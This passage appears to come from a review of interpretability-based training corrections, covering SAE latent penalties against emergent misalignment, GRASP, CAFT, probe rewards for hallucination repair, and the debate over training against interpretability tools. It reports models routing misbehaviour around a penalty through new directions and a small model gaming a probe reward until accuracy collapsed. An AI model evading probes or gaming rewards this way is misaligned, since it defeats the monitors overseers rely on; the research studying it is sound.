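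The researchers considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their function as the model changed, so that penalising them no longer had the same effect. The layers above the 20th, which the penalty doesn't reach, might have learned to recreate the misbehaviour. Or the layers up to the 20th might have found directions that the 20 latents don't cover.

Their evidence against a change of function is fairly weak. The SAE still reconstructed the model's activations accurately after the longer training, and earlier work suggests that latents are often stable under fine-tuning. But an SAE could reconstruct activations well overall even if a few of its latents had changed function.

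They had stronger evidence that the upper layers were not the main cause. Misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. In another test, they let the misaligned model write its answers but replaced its layer-20 activations at each new token with those of the original model. The misaligned answers disappeared, incoherence did not rise, and the model refused only 2% of prompts. The test left the upper layers unchanged, so they could not have been producing the misalignment on their own.

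The remaining explanation is new directions at or below layer 20. When the researchers repeated their search on the misbehaving model, they found another 20 latents that could induce and repair the failure. These scored 14 points on average, against 24 for the original set. Penalising 100 latents drawn from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the model had bypassed the penalty on a fixed set of features at a single layer. They propose penalising several layers or adjusting the penalty as training proceeds.

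*Conditional misalignment* reports that other fixes for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data or inoculation prompts, can leave a model that behaves well on standard tests but misbehaves when a question contains cues from its original training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test prompts are general, so they don't show whether a model trained on bad financial advice would misbehave more widely in a conversation about money.

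### Removing a concept instead of penalising it

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT). The developer first identifies directions that represent an unwanted concept, then removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For directions $v_i$ of length one at right angles to each other, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - \sum_i (h\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

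The model can't reduce its training loss by using these directions, so training is less likely to strengthen them. CAFT is also less selective than BLOCK-EM's penalty. If the original model has a component of 0.4 along a direction and fine-tuning would raise it to 1.1, CAFT removes all 1.1, whereas BLOCK-EM penalises only the increase of 0.7.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that this kind of removal reduces bias, but they object that someone has to know the unwanted concept in advance, and emergent misalignment came as a surprise. They add that the original model may have been using the removed direction for something useful.

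An independent test of CAFT gave weak results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three small models on documents that implanted false facts. Such fine-tuning biases a model's activations towards the documents' subject matter, and ablating five directions to prevent this reduced the bias only modestly. The researchers took the directions from average differences between the models before and after fine-tuning and did not select them by meaning, so the experiment tests the removal step more than the value of interpreting concepts first.

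Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, GRASP, dispenses with the interpretation. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting change to each set of weights, which it describes with an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start, removing the pattern from every gradient $g$, the matrix of proposed changes to the weights:

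$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The original model keeps whatever it already had along this pattern, but training can't add to it.

The method works if the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. The researchers prove that it will be if the unwanted factor is much the same in every example, the task varies, and the original model predicts the factor poorly enough to produce large gradients. Suppose the factor's gradient is ten times the size of the task's average gradient, and the task spreads evenly over 16 separate patterns. Ignoring sampling noise, the error is then at most $2 \times 0.1/\sqrt{16} = 0.05$, so the directions the method finds overlap at least 95% with the true ones.

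In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the task performance. In a much smaller model, it cut the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice about fivefold. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, GRASP more than halved the model's drift to the right on unrelated political questions. On insecure code, GRASP beat the alternatives they tested, including those that used labelled directions, on both safety and task performance.

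Unlike BLOCK-EM, GRASP can find its target without examples of the failure, so it could in principle prevent an error that nobody has noticed. If its conditions don't hold, the mathematical guarantee disappears, but the procedure as written still removes the strongest pattern, which might be part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that a developer can inspect the pattern and judge whether to remove it, which would reintroduce some interpretation.

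### Starting from a named concept

Other methods start with a property that a person can name and that the model should either ignore or use.

In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, including one to detect toxic requests, on the activations of Mistral-7B, an open language model. For each SAE latent, GPT-4o-mini read the ten pieces of text that activated it most, summarised them and rated their relevance to the task using a human-written guideline. A latent for requests to find someone's home counted as relevant to toxicity, and one for the word "According" did not. The researchers then removed the irrelevant latents from the classifier's input and penalised its weights for pointing in those latents' directions.

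The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 41.0 to 50.4 for toxic requests, compared with 44.8 for the best competing method. Gains on two other tasks were smaller. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. When the researchers removed the latents without applying the penalty, the toxicity F1 score was 40.8, no better than without the method. Wu and colleagues explain that a classifier can recover a deleted feature from features correlated with it, much as an applicant's first name can reveal their gender after an employer deletes the gender field.

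Unlike BLOCK-EM, Wu and colleagues' method removes a latent only if it has a clear meaning, so a harmful latent that GPT-4o-mini can't summarise stays in. Their main comparisons don't include a penalty on the same number of random latents, so it is hard to tell how much interpreting the latents contributed.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a similar procedure to predict from hospital discharge notes whether patients will die within 30 days. A language model picks out latents that respond to templates, separators and other aspects of the paperwork, and the method subtracts all of them during fine-tuning. Models trained this way predicted deaths better than the same models with ordinary fine-tuning.

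In *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) encourage relevant features rather than suppress irrelevant ones. Their model looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and they chose microaneurysms, small lesions that are an early sign of the disease, as the concept. They cut lesions out of a few annotated images and pasted them onto healthy ones, then did the same with patches of healthy tissue for comparison. The difference in the model's activations between the two sets gave them a direction for the concept, and they added a loss term that drew the model's activations towards it.

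Balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight, rose modestly, from 57.2% to 58.3% on average across five datasets from other sources, while accuracy on the original dataset fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. The method had minimal effect on the largest network tested. It also needed carefully chosen settings. When the researchers added artificial markers that gave away the diagnosis and tuned the method on images with the same markers, it barely helped, because models that used the markers scored well during tuning. They had to use settings from a separate experiment with simple shapes instead.

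An older method, from Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, doesn't involve concepts inside the network at all. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image in a way that preserves its layout, so an activation in one corner of a layer corresponds to the same corner of the image. A person marks the misleading part of each image with a mask, and training penalises the activations underneath:

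$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert M^l \odot A^l\big\rVert_1$$

Here $A^l$ is the map of activations at layer $l$ and $M^l$ is the mask, scaled to the same size. An activation of 0.8 entirely under the mask adds 0.8 to that layer's total, and one outside it adds nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays to which they had added text tags, "ABC" for healthy patients and "XYZ" for those with pneumonia. An ordinary network did very well, but its score collapsed when they swapped the tags. With the penalty, all three networks they tried performed about as well as networks trained on clean images, and swapping the tags made little difference.

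The masks didn't have to be perfect. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on clean images equal to as little as 1% of the data, and used the areas it ignored as masks. This worked well for pneumonia but unreliably for grading arthritis in knee X-rays. With random masks, two of the three pneumonia networks kept using the tags. Penalising random latents in BLOCK-EM also achieved little.

### What each method must know in advance

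| Method | What the developer must have beforehand | Who interprets the internal features |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK-EM | A misaligned copy of the model, prompts that expose the failure and a way to score it | Nobody |
| GRASP | An ordinary fine-tuned copy, and reason to think the unwanted factor dominates the change in its weights | Nobody, though a developer may inspect the result |
| CAFT | Directions that represent the unwanted concept | The developer |
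| Wu and colleagues | A written guideline on what is relevant to the task | A language model |
| Mu and Chen | A way to tell medical content from features of the paperwork | A language model |
| Corbetta and colleagues | A medically relevant concept and a few annotated images of it | The developer chooses the concept, and the method finds its direction |
| Zhang and colleagues | The location of the misleading signal, or a small set of images without it | Nobody |

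Much of this knowledge is about the task rather than the network. A radiologist can mark a text tag on an X-ray without knowing anything about activations, and before any model has made a mistake because of it. BLOCK-EM's developers don't need this expertise, but they have to see the failure first. A hospital that knows its scanners print different tags could use Zhang and colleagues' method straight away. One that doesn't know what spurious cue its model relies on would have to collect errors or rely on GRASP's assumptions.

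## Using a readout of the model's internals as a reward

The penalties in the previous section act directly on a model's activations. Reinforcement learning can use the activations less directly, by having a probe score those that accompany each answer and using the score as the reward. Training then changes the weights in whatever way makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to the same question, and a probe estimates the probability $r_i$ that answer $i$ is correct. A common method compares each score with the average of the others:

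$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and each is compared with the average of the other three, the first has an advantage of $0.9 - 0.37 = 0.53$ and the last has $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable. The score applies only to the finished answer, whereas with a penalty, training also calculates how each activation should change to lower the probe's reading.

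Developers want such a reward mainly because checking answers can be expensive. A program can check a sum, but checking a short biography takes a person or a language model with a search engine. Many developers therefore train a *reward model*, usually another language model, to predict the result of the check. A probe could be a much smaller substitute. In *Right Makes Might* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that a simple probe on a model's activations predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

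A developer can also use the probe's score without rewarding the model for it. They can use it to pick the best of several finished answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or they can combine it with a check they already trust, either by multiplying the check's result by the score or by using the score to set the baseline an answer has to beat. A probe that is excellent at picking answers can still ruin a model when it is used as the reward.

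### Rewarding a model for repairing its claims

A *hallucination* is a false claim that a language model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. They work for Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and they call their method *reinforcement learning from feature rewards*. It has five steps:

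1. Have the original model write detailed answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracts the checkable claims and looks each one up on the web.
2. Train one probe to locate claims in the text and a second to estimate the probability that a claim is false, using Gemini's verdicts as labels.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, show it to the model in a separate context and ask the model to maintain, retract or correct it.
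4. Grade the retraction or correction with one of two further probes, which the researchers trained to imitate Gemini's grades of earlier attempts.
5. Use the grade as the reward and update the model's weights.

To produce the labels, Gemini extracted about five million claims, or 65 per answer, and checked each one twice. The researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed, and 23% of the claims were unsupported. Only 14.7% of the original model's attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of its retractions succeeded. Because retracting is so much easier, the researchers steered training towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

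The reward was $\ell \times s \times p$, where $p$ was the probe's grade. The original model scored the repair for legibility ($\ell$) and for having substance and staying on topic ($s$). There was no reason to expect the probes to measure either quality.

The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the repair, not those of the model being trained. Changes to the trained model's internal representations could therefore raise its reward only by changing the text it wrote.

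The researchers decided that false claims were the fault to correct and wrote the rules for grading repairs. The probes then learned whatever in the activations matched the labels, and nobody had to interpret the direction they found. As a rough check afterwards, the researchers looked at which words the reward probes weighted most. These were mainly names and relations, though in one failed correction they were punctuation marks. Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as the model's belief about a claim, but the training would run the same way if that interpretation were wrong.

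### Where the 58% comes from

The full system cut hallucinations by 58%. In this version, the model writes 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, the reward probes help to choose one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. For every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the result breaks down as follows:

| What happened | False claims |
|---|---|
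| The trained model made fewer of them in the first place | 10 |
| Earlier repairs in the text led the model to make fewer later on | 35 |
| Repairs resolved them directly, on net | 13 |
| They remained in the answer | 42 |

Running the trained model without the probes would remove only the first 10. The rest of the improvement was a by-product, since training rewarded the model for its repairs and never for its original answers.

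The same monitoring and inserted repairs cut hallucinations by about 31% in the original model, without any training. Training accounts for most of the other 27 points, because choosing among 32 repairs added little. Goodfire acknowledges in *Features as Rewards*, a post accompanying the paper, that part of the benefit comes simply from placing repairs in the answer. The model seems to hallucinate less in the sentences that follow its own retraction.

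The monitor caught only 56% of the false claims (its *recall*), though 85% of the claims it flagged were false (its *precision*). Of every 100 false claims the trained model still made, the system missed 44, corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. With the repairs kept out of the answer, precision was 88% and recall was 61%.

The method's clearest advantage is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. These figures exclude the earlier cost of having Gemini check the five million claims used to train the probes.

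The side effects were small. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, down from 63.6 before training, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and evaluated the final result, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini misjudges certain kinds of claim, the probes may have learned the same mistakes, and the evaluation wouldn't detect them. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

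They also don't report results for any model trained directly on Gemini's grades, or on a low-compute reward model that reads only the text. But they asked Gemma to grade its own repairs in writing, and choosing among 256 repairs with the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing with these grades. Gemma's activations evidently held information that it did not express when asked. But the experiment doesn't show how much the internals add over other ways of training on the same labels, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

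Goodfire suggests several reasons a model might have this information and not use it. The model may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for fact from those that call for fiction, or its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers over accurate ones. The parts of the network that check facts may also have little influence on the parts that produce claims.

### A good selector and a bad reward

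In a Stanford course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got a much worse result from a more accurate probe. They used a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, with a reward from a short program that checks whether the answer is right. Then they trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be right from the model's activations at the end of its reasoning.

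The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time. When the model attempted each problem 16 times and the probe picked one of the answers, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. On the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, the model was right 98% of the time. A model three times the size gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.974 and an accuracy gain of 8.6 points.

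Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the reward and continued training for 100 steps. The exact program kept checking the answers but no longer affected the training.

| Training step | Probe's average score | Score from the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 |

By the end, the probe scored nearly every answer as correct, and accuracy had fallen by 25 points. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model that had not undergone any reinforcement learning, accuracy on the model's first answer fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

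The cause was a confound in the probe's training data. Correct equations tended to come with orderly reasoning, including phrases such as "step by step", numbered lists and words like "verified", and the probe responded to this style as well as to correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy checked each answer for seven markers of the style. Before the probe was used as the reward, answers with more markers were somewhat more likely to be right (a correlation of 0.32). After the second run, every answer had at least three markers and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. In one of these answers, the equation used each number once but came to 84 instead of the target of 25.

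This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A detector used as a training target can stop detecting the fault.

Someone who knew what the probe responded to might have predicted the failure, but so might someone who had tested it on wrong answers written in the same orderly style, without examining the direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training a probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but they did not try it.

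They tested whether the probe's direction affected accuracy or only correlated with correctness. They steered the model trained on exact checks along that direction and, for comparison, along a random one. Across three strengths, accuracy with the probe's direction was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with the random one, which they treat as no effect. When they repeated the test after training with the probe as the reward, the probe's direction had an 8-point advantage at the middle strength. Another direction that predicted correctness, but that training had not targeted, had no such advantage. They conclude that training gave the probe's direction some causal effect on accuracy, where before it had only correlated with correctness.

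This conclusion is overstated. At the middle strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction, 23.7% with no steering and 17.0% with the random direction. Most of the 8-point gap between the two directions therefore came from the random direction making the model worse. A stronger push along the probe's direction reduced accuracy to 17.5%. With about 100 attempts per condition, a handful of answers could produce differences of this size.

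### Keeping the exact check in charge

Yeung and Ramaswamy also describe ways to give the probe a limited role in training. One uses its scores as the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of the exact check and $v_j$ is the probe's score for another answer to the same problem. If an answer is right and the probe gives the others 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the baseline is their mean, 0.6, and the advantage is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. An answer's baseline doesn't depend on that answer, so a bad probe can make training noisier but can't change what training rewards on average. This argument is theoretical, as Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for the comparison but did not run it.

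The researchers tested a reward that multiplies the probe's score by the exact check's score. The exact check gives a readable but wrong answer 0.1, so that answer can earn at most 0.1 even if the probe is certain it is right. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the exact check alone. In another design, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and learned only from the four that the probe rated highest, with the exact check still supplying the reward. Its accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted one attempt per problem, but neither model collapsed.

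All of these designs need an exact check, and a developer who has one can train on it directly. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that such safeguards matter more on tasks without an exact check, but on those tasks the safeguards would have nothing reliable to multiply or compare with.

As a partial solution for open-ended tasks, Prasad and colleagues propose using a resource-intensive checker only when the probe is uncertain. This would not have caught the Countdown failure, because the probe's confidence rose as the answers got worse. Checking a random sample of answers would have exposed the failure quickly.

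### Why one reward worked and the other failed

Prasad and colleagues trained their model against probes for 360 steps, and its behaviour improved. Goodfire attributes much of the improvement to running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also read a separate copy, but they replaced that copy each round with the latest version of the model, so changes in the model's internal representations could affect its reward.

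The frozen copy probably isn't the whole explanation. The misleading style in the Countdown answers was visible in the text, and a frozen copy would have read the same text. The two studies also differ in other ways that could matter:

- Gemma is about 24 times the size of the Countdown model.
- Goodfire's probes learned from hundreds of thousands of graded repairs and read activations across a whole repair. The Countdown probe read a single token.
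- Goodfire's reward included separate scores for legibility and relevance.
- A general style of reasoning may be a more tempting shortcut in arithmetic than in correcting a named fact.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested probe rewards only on the half-billion-parameter model, using one puzzle and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Their result shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still be unsafe as a reward, but not how often such rewards fail in larger models.

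### Whether the probe still works afterwards

A developer who trains on a probe may also want to use it later to monitor the model. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked equally well for choosing repairs whether they used the trained model's activations or the original model's, though they tested this on only one training run. The probes that flag false claims also remained useful, but the model had never been trained against them.

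Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using a toxicity probe to train a version of Gemma-3-1B that had no safety training. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 hostile comments, and the researchers used the probe to identify the least and most toxic reply in each set. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one, using direct preference optimization. The probe was used only to compare texts, as a reward would be.

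Probe-based training reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Training with an ordinary classifier that read only the text did slightly better, reducing them to 11%. New probes trained to detect toxicity in the finished model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.926 after probe-based training, but only 0.770 after training with the text classifier. When ten probes judged the replies together, the AUROC was 0.992. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning the probe's preferences helps preserve the distinction the probe reads.

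The second method used the probe's estimate of toxicity as a direct penalty while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used for the penalty became slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.942 instead of 0.974, but a newly trained probe recovered the difference.

These results favour using a probe to rank answers rather than penalising activations directly. They are tentative, because Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and tested it on 100 prompts, so the gap between 14% and 11% is three replies. The results also don't show whether the preferred method removed toxic reasoning or only toxic wording. If it removed only the wording, a probe that still detects toxicity would be detecting something the training left in place.

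Ordinary reinforcement learning may have little effect on how well a probe works. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, the arithmetic-error probes showed no drift across 13 checkpoints, with AUROC staying between 0.798 and 0.840. The method could detect change where it existed, since a probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer, though it was close to chance at the reasoning steps.

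The Countdown model's internals changed more when the exact check was the reward. The AUROC of a probe trained afresh on each version rose from 0.912 to 0.982, but a probe trained on the earlier version still scored 0.953 on the later one. In both studies, a probe built before training would therefore have remained usable after it. However, these models were learning from checked answers, so neither result shows that a probe remains usable when it supplies the reward.

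### The rule against training on interpretability tools

Some people think developers should never train on such probes. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers may train a model on its outputs, but never on how it produced them or on a tool that examines how it did so. Developers need these tools to detect misbehavior, and he expects training on them to make them useless for that. His rule applies even to features that people can understand.

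Goodfire drew this criticism in early 2026, when it published its plans for guiding training with interpretability. In an online discussion, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one participant wondered whether the company could avoid the problem by splitting what a model learns from each example into meaningful components and choosing which to keep. Another replied that this would work only if Goodfire could identify and correctly interpret all the components, and that it can't. On this view, partial understanding doesn't make the practice safe, because training pressure shifts to whatever remains unexplained. The hallucination experiment did not use this kind of splitting.

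In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, responds to the general worry. He agrees that naively training against a probe makes the probe lose its effectiveness, but says that fairly simple changes, such as reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model, have held up in experiments. He also proposes using faster tools to guide training and separate, more thorough ones to test the finished model. McGrath calls such solutions hypothetical for now, and notes that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together.

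The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research but doesn't endorse using internals to train leading models. It argues that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs is a question for experiments. The author is more worried about putting a probe in the loss than in the reward, and most worried about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model changes. The author also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that the rule is meant to protect.

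Replies to the essay disagreed about the risk. One expected a reward to damage a wider range of probes than a direct penalty would, but Wehner and Fritz's small experiment suggests the opposite. Another said that many reward models are already effectively a probe on a network's last layer, with no obvious harm to interpretability so far. A third objected that companies will use any useful technique until someone proves that it hides faults, and said they should show beforehand that it doesn't.

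Steven Byrnes has no opinion on Goodfire itself, but he discusses this kind of training in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He accepts Mowshowitz's rule for language models, unless interpretability someday becomes good enough to detect all bad reasoning, which he considers unlikely. He defends interpretability-based training for a different kind of system, modelled on his account of the brain, in which beliefs and desires are trained separately. A person can feel distress when they learn that a faraway friend is suffering, so a belief can trigger the brain's reward system. That reward changes what the person wants but does not directly change the belief. In such a system, an interpretability tool could read the beliefs while its output trained only the desires. Byrnes later added that the reward could still undermine the tool indirectly, and he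 presents the design as worth studying rather than as a solution.

Much of this argument is about faults that only an interpretability tool could reveal. Hallucinations are an easier case, because Prasad and colleagues could check the trained model's claims on the web. Yeung and Ramaswamy noticed their model's collapse because a program was still marking its answers. A developer who rewarded a model for scoring as honest on a probe might have no comparable check, and would then have to rely on other tools for reading the same model's internals.

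## Whether readable features make better corrections

Most of the corrections in the previous sections worked without anyone knowing what the features meant, but they might have worked better with readable features. To find out, researchers need an automated way to measure how readable a feature is, because an SAE can have a million latents.

### How researchers score readability

The usual method takes two language models. The first reads passages in which a latent is strongly active and writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "watermelons". The second gets the description and tries to predict where the latent will be active in other text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe three common versions of this test:

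- In *simulation*, the second model predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
- In *detection*, it sorts whole passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't.
- In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

The scores agree moderately well with people's judgements. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced detection and fuzzing, reports that the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

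A latent can have a high readability score and still fail to activate on passages that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by having a language model write ten new passages in the style of those that activate a latent. Of 1,347 latents with readability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not seem to explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. This matters for corrections because penalizing a "harmful requests" latent has no direct effect on harmful requests that don't activate it.

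The score of an individual latent also depends heavily on chance. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring with different texts, example passages, describing models and wordings, and calculated how much of the variation came from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

When only the random draw of passages changed, this share was 0.18 for detection on one language model and 0.07 on another. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the next about as much as they would by chance. Scores averaged over many latents varied much less between draws.

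Some tests can be passed without reading the description. In the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, passages that didn't activate the latent had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, and those that did had 1.9. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) wrote a rule that only counts the marks. Given the number of marks on the inactive passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, while language models that read the descriptions reached 83.8%. Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut, and does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a description is accurate if a rule that ignores the description can score 0.97.

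A readable latent also need not reflect anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for readability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs can also get similar scores on a trained network and on one with random weights.

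Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in 2025 that averaging readability scores over latents gives a rare latent as much weight as a common one. Suppose that 99 latents score 1 for readability and are each active on one token in a thousand, while one latent scores 0 and is active on half of all tokens. The average score is 0.99, but about 83% of the activity comes from the unreadable latent.

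### Ninety autoencoders

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more readable latents are better for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The sparsest SAEs used about 50 latents per token and the densest about 820.

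Each SAE got a readability score from a detection test on its latents. The test uses unmarked passages, so the shortcut Chen found doesn't apply.

For the steering score, the researchers sampled 100 described latents from each SAE. They steered the model with each latent in turn while it followed everyday instructions. If the description is "cake", for example, the model should start to bring cake into its answers. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the researchers combined the ratings:

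$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a model gets no credit for incoherent text about cake. The researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the score.

They then compared 4,005 pairs of SAEs to see how often the more readable SAE was also better for steering. They summarised the result with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree, adjusted for ties. It was 0.298, so the rankings agreed in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

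The correlation was modest overall, but it was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero among the densest. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the correlation averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from differences in sparsity.

Most latents are poor levers, and the researchers suspected that these were obscuring the relationship. They therefore looked for latents that make a large difference to the model's next word. For each latent, they measured how much amplifying it changed

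$$C_1 = -\log p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.22. They ranked the latents by the size of the change in either direction, tried out groups of high-ranking ones and kept the best group for each SAE. Average steering scores roughly doubled, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the larger Gemma model.

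With these latents, the correlation between readability and steering fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. One SAE design, TopK, was an exception at 0.47. Wang and colleagues suggest that readability could even be harmful among the best steering latents, but none of the negative correlations they found was statistically significant.

In the second result, the readability score still covered the SAE as a whole, while the steering score covered only the selected latents. The study therefore shows that the best latents for steering don't tend to work better in SAEs that are more readable overall, but it doesn't show whether those latents are themselves readable.

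The steering test also favours readable latents, because the judge looks for the concept named in the description. A latent with a wrong description can't score well, however strongly it affects the model. Given this advantage, one would expect a stronger correlation than 0.298.

Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to steering, and there are good reasons not to extend them to training. Their test scores a latent on how well it adds a topic to an answer, whereas a correction usually has to suppress something without harming the model's other abilities. Training also changes the weights, so the model can learn to make the same error through other features, as happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. Readable features might help a developer foresee which other features those would be, but this is uncertain. A test would penalise readable and unreadable latents that affect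 the same error equally strongly, then compare the error rates on new inputs.

### Why a useful feature may be unreadable

A feature can be useful without corresponding to anything a person would notice. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered training images very slightly, so that an existing classifier assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog to a person while the classifier called it a cat. They labelled that image "cat" and trained a new classifier on a dataset of images whose labels looked wrong to a person.

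The new classifier had never seen a correctly labelled image, but it got about 63% of ordinary test images right. With ten classes, guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues always changed the label to the next class on the list, so the visible content of each image was consistently paired with the wrong class. Accuracy was still about 44%. The faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned class. The researchers called these patterns *non-robust features*, because they predict the class well but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

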